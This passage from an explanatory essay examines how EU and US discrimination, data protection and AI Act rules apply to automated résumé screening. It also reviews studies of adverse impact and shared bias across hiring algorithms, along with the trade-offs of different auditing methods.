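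If a model writes "probably Indian" in an applicant's file, the hospital has created special-category data, even if the guess is wrong. The law is less clear if the model only gives the résumé a lower score and never names an ethnicity. The résumé's language line can reveal ethnic origin, so on a broad reading of these cases, it is special-category data from the start. But almost every résumé contains something that hints at ethnicity, religion or politics, so the same reading would require an exception for ordinary recruitment. The Court has not ruled on a case like this one.

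European discrimination law applies regardless of how the data is classified. Under the Race Equality Directive, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU Court of Justice applied the directive to a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. A shopkeeper who was not Roma could bring a claim because she suffered the same disadvantage. By analogy, a Dutch nurse who had learned Tamil might have a claim if a hiring model put Tamil speakers at a disadvantage. But the cue must still be connected with ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

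The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which adds duties for providers and employers. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. The Act also bans systems that deduce race or political opinions from biometric data such as facial images, but this ban does not cover résumé text.

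The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties for hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an employer should check the amended Act before relying on either date.

### Where the law protects political affiliation

An applicant's membership in a party's youth wing or a climate group can indicate which party they support. Title VII doesn't list political affiliation as a protected trait, so a private American employer can often reject someone for supporting a particular party. Whether the applicant is protected depends on the place and the type of employer.

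| Employer or place | Protection in hiring |
|---|---|
| Private employers under US federal law | None for political affiliation as such |
| US federal civil service | A 1978 law bans discrimination by political affiliation |
| US state and local government | The First Amendment protects affiliation, except in posts where party loyalty is relevant |
| Washington, DC | Local law covers belonging to or endorsing a political party |
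| New York State | State law covers off-duty campaigning, fundraising and running for office |
| European Union | The GDPR protects data on political opinions, but EU employment directives do not ban political discrimination |
| Northern Ireland | Employment law covers political opinion |

In the EU, an employer that infers an applicant's politics may therefore break data protection law, while each country's employment law governs whether the employer may reject the applicant for those politics. In New York, the detail that hints at an applicant's politics may itself be protected, because state law also forbids employers to refuse to hire people for lawful recreation outside working hours, including hobbies. An applicant marked down for belonging to a hunting club might have a claim there without proving that the model treated membership as a sign of party affiliation.

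### Counting by position

Under all these laws, an auditor has to decide what to count. American guidance compares selection rates job by job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real applicants, shows how much comparing by job matters. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted through the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

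Pymetrics assessed applicants through online games rather than using language models to read their résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to tell at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, and the classifier recommended every applicant who scored above 0.5. The classifier did not receive names, colleges or hobbies, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

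The researchers counted adverse impact when a group's selection-rate ratio was under 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The significance test is:

z = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. The hospital's figures give z = 0.20 ÷ 0.069, or about 2.9. With the same rates but only 30 applicants in each group, z falls to about 1.6, and the hospital would pass the significance test despite a ratio of 0.60.

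| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to White applicants | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |

When all the applications are pooled, the results for Black and Asian applicants comfortably pass the four-fifths test, as pymetrics had found in an earlier analysis. The adverse impact appears when each position is analyzed separately. If applicants to the affected positions had been as successful as the best-performing group, the software would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

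Chance could produce some of these results, since the test for each position compares a group with whichever other group happened to do best. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of positions they tested, which lowered the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The same procedure found adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5% of positions, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The study can't show whether the gaps were unlawful, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and didn't know whether a less discriminatory model was available.

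New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers into one calculation, which would hide gaps like these.

Even a count by position could miss the penalty for listing Tamil. Suppose 100 Asian nurses apply for one post and ten of them list Tamil. If the model selects 30% of those ten and 50% of all other applicants, it selects 48% of the Asian applicants, which is 0.96 times the rate for non-Asian applicants. An auditor who uses the standard racial categories would see almost no difference. To find the penalty, the auditor would need either finer categories or matched résumés that differ only in the language line.

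### When many employers use similar models

A rejected nurse can apply to another hospital, but that may not help if it uses the same software. Of the people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumptions.

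Some of this is unsurprising, because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues compared the pattern with a large correspondence audit of American companies by Kline, Rose and Walters, where rejections by different employers looked independent. But that audit used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would face repeated rejection even from employers that shared no software. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of employers sharing a vendor.

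In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether language models from different companies share biases. They gave ten open-weight models a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. They used 760 such pairs across 76 occupations. Each model made every choice 20 times, with the candidates in both orders, first as a base model and then after further training.

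The further-trained models generally preferred Black, female and younger candidates. The age penalty ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points and was larger than in the base version for eight of the ten models. Across checkpoints from one family, Olmo, the penalty appeared to grow when developers trained the model on examples of good answers. Deleting names would not remove the age penalty, because a model can estimate age from a graduation date. But the rest of the profile stayed the same, so some models may have been reacting to a career that looked short for the person's age.

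Bone and colleagues called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The share of candidates who were systemically excluded rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% after further training. After that training, the share was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for those under 40.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.38 once demographic differences were set aside, while the correlation between their biases rose by 0.09. The experiment also forced a choice between the same two people every time. If ten good judges see the same pair, the weaker candidate will lose ten times, so a high exclusion rate can reflect accuracy. The difference between older and younger candidates is better evidence of shared bias than the overall exclusion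 rate.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects to the idea that a shared algorithm shuts people out, because in a real market an applicant who loses one paired comparison would face different rivals elsewhere. If every hospital ranks nurses in the same order and hires the best one still available, a nurse whom the first hospital passes over moves up the list at the second. The objection is weaker for software with a fixed cut-off, like pymetrics, because an applicant below the cut-off stays below it however many others find jobs.

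Bone and colleagues propose a standard audit as the remedy, so that regulators can compare the biases of many employers. An age penalty of three points may look minor at one hospital, but it matters more if every hospital in a city applies it.

### Testing for a trait the screener cannot see

To find out whether the Tamil line harms Indian applicants, the hospital needs to know which applicants are Indian, which is the information it removed. It can test the screener without giving it that information, but every way of doing so has a drawback.

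Employers can learn applicants' ethnicity most directly by asking for it on a separate form that neither the model nor the recruiters can see. Many people leave such forms blank. Only 40% of pymetrics applicants had reported their race, and the gaps between racial groups could look different if those who declined had done unusually well or badly. In the United States, federal approval for collecting applicant data under the selection guidelines runs until 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

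An auditor can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods, as American lending regulators have done. Errors in the estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If the estimate is right for 80% of people in each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. In Europe, this method also creates the inferred special-category data that the hospital may have been trying to avoid.

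A correspondence audit avoids the privacy problem because the applicants are invented. However, it tests only the cues the auditor thought of, and other cues for the same group may give a different result. It also can't show how many real applicants the penalty affects.

The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process special-category data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception covers only providers, so a hospital that buys its screener would have to rely on the vendor's tests. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the exception to organisations that use the systems.

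American policy is moving in the opposite direction. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argues that companies have used the data to favour some groups in hiring and promotion, and that investigators can still subpoena what they need. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, says discrimination will be harder to prove without the data. The reports counted only employees, so they could not have shown how a screener treated the applicants it rejected.

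An American hospital that finds a gap can't respond by adding points for Indian applicants, because the 1991 law forbids adjusting scores or cut-offs by race. Deleting the language field for everyone could also be risky, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The hospital would have a stronger legal position if it removed the field because languages are irrelevant to the job, and did so before scoring anyone, unlike the city in *Ricci*, which acted after it had seen who passed.

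These risks give employers and vendors a reason not to examine their systems. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from following pymetrics in sharing data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.
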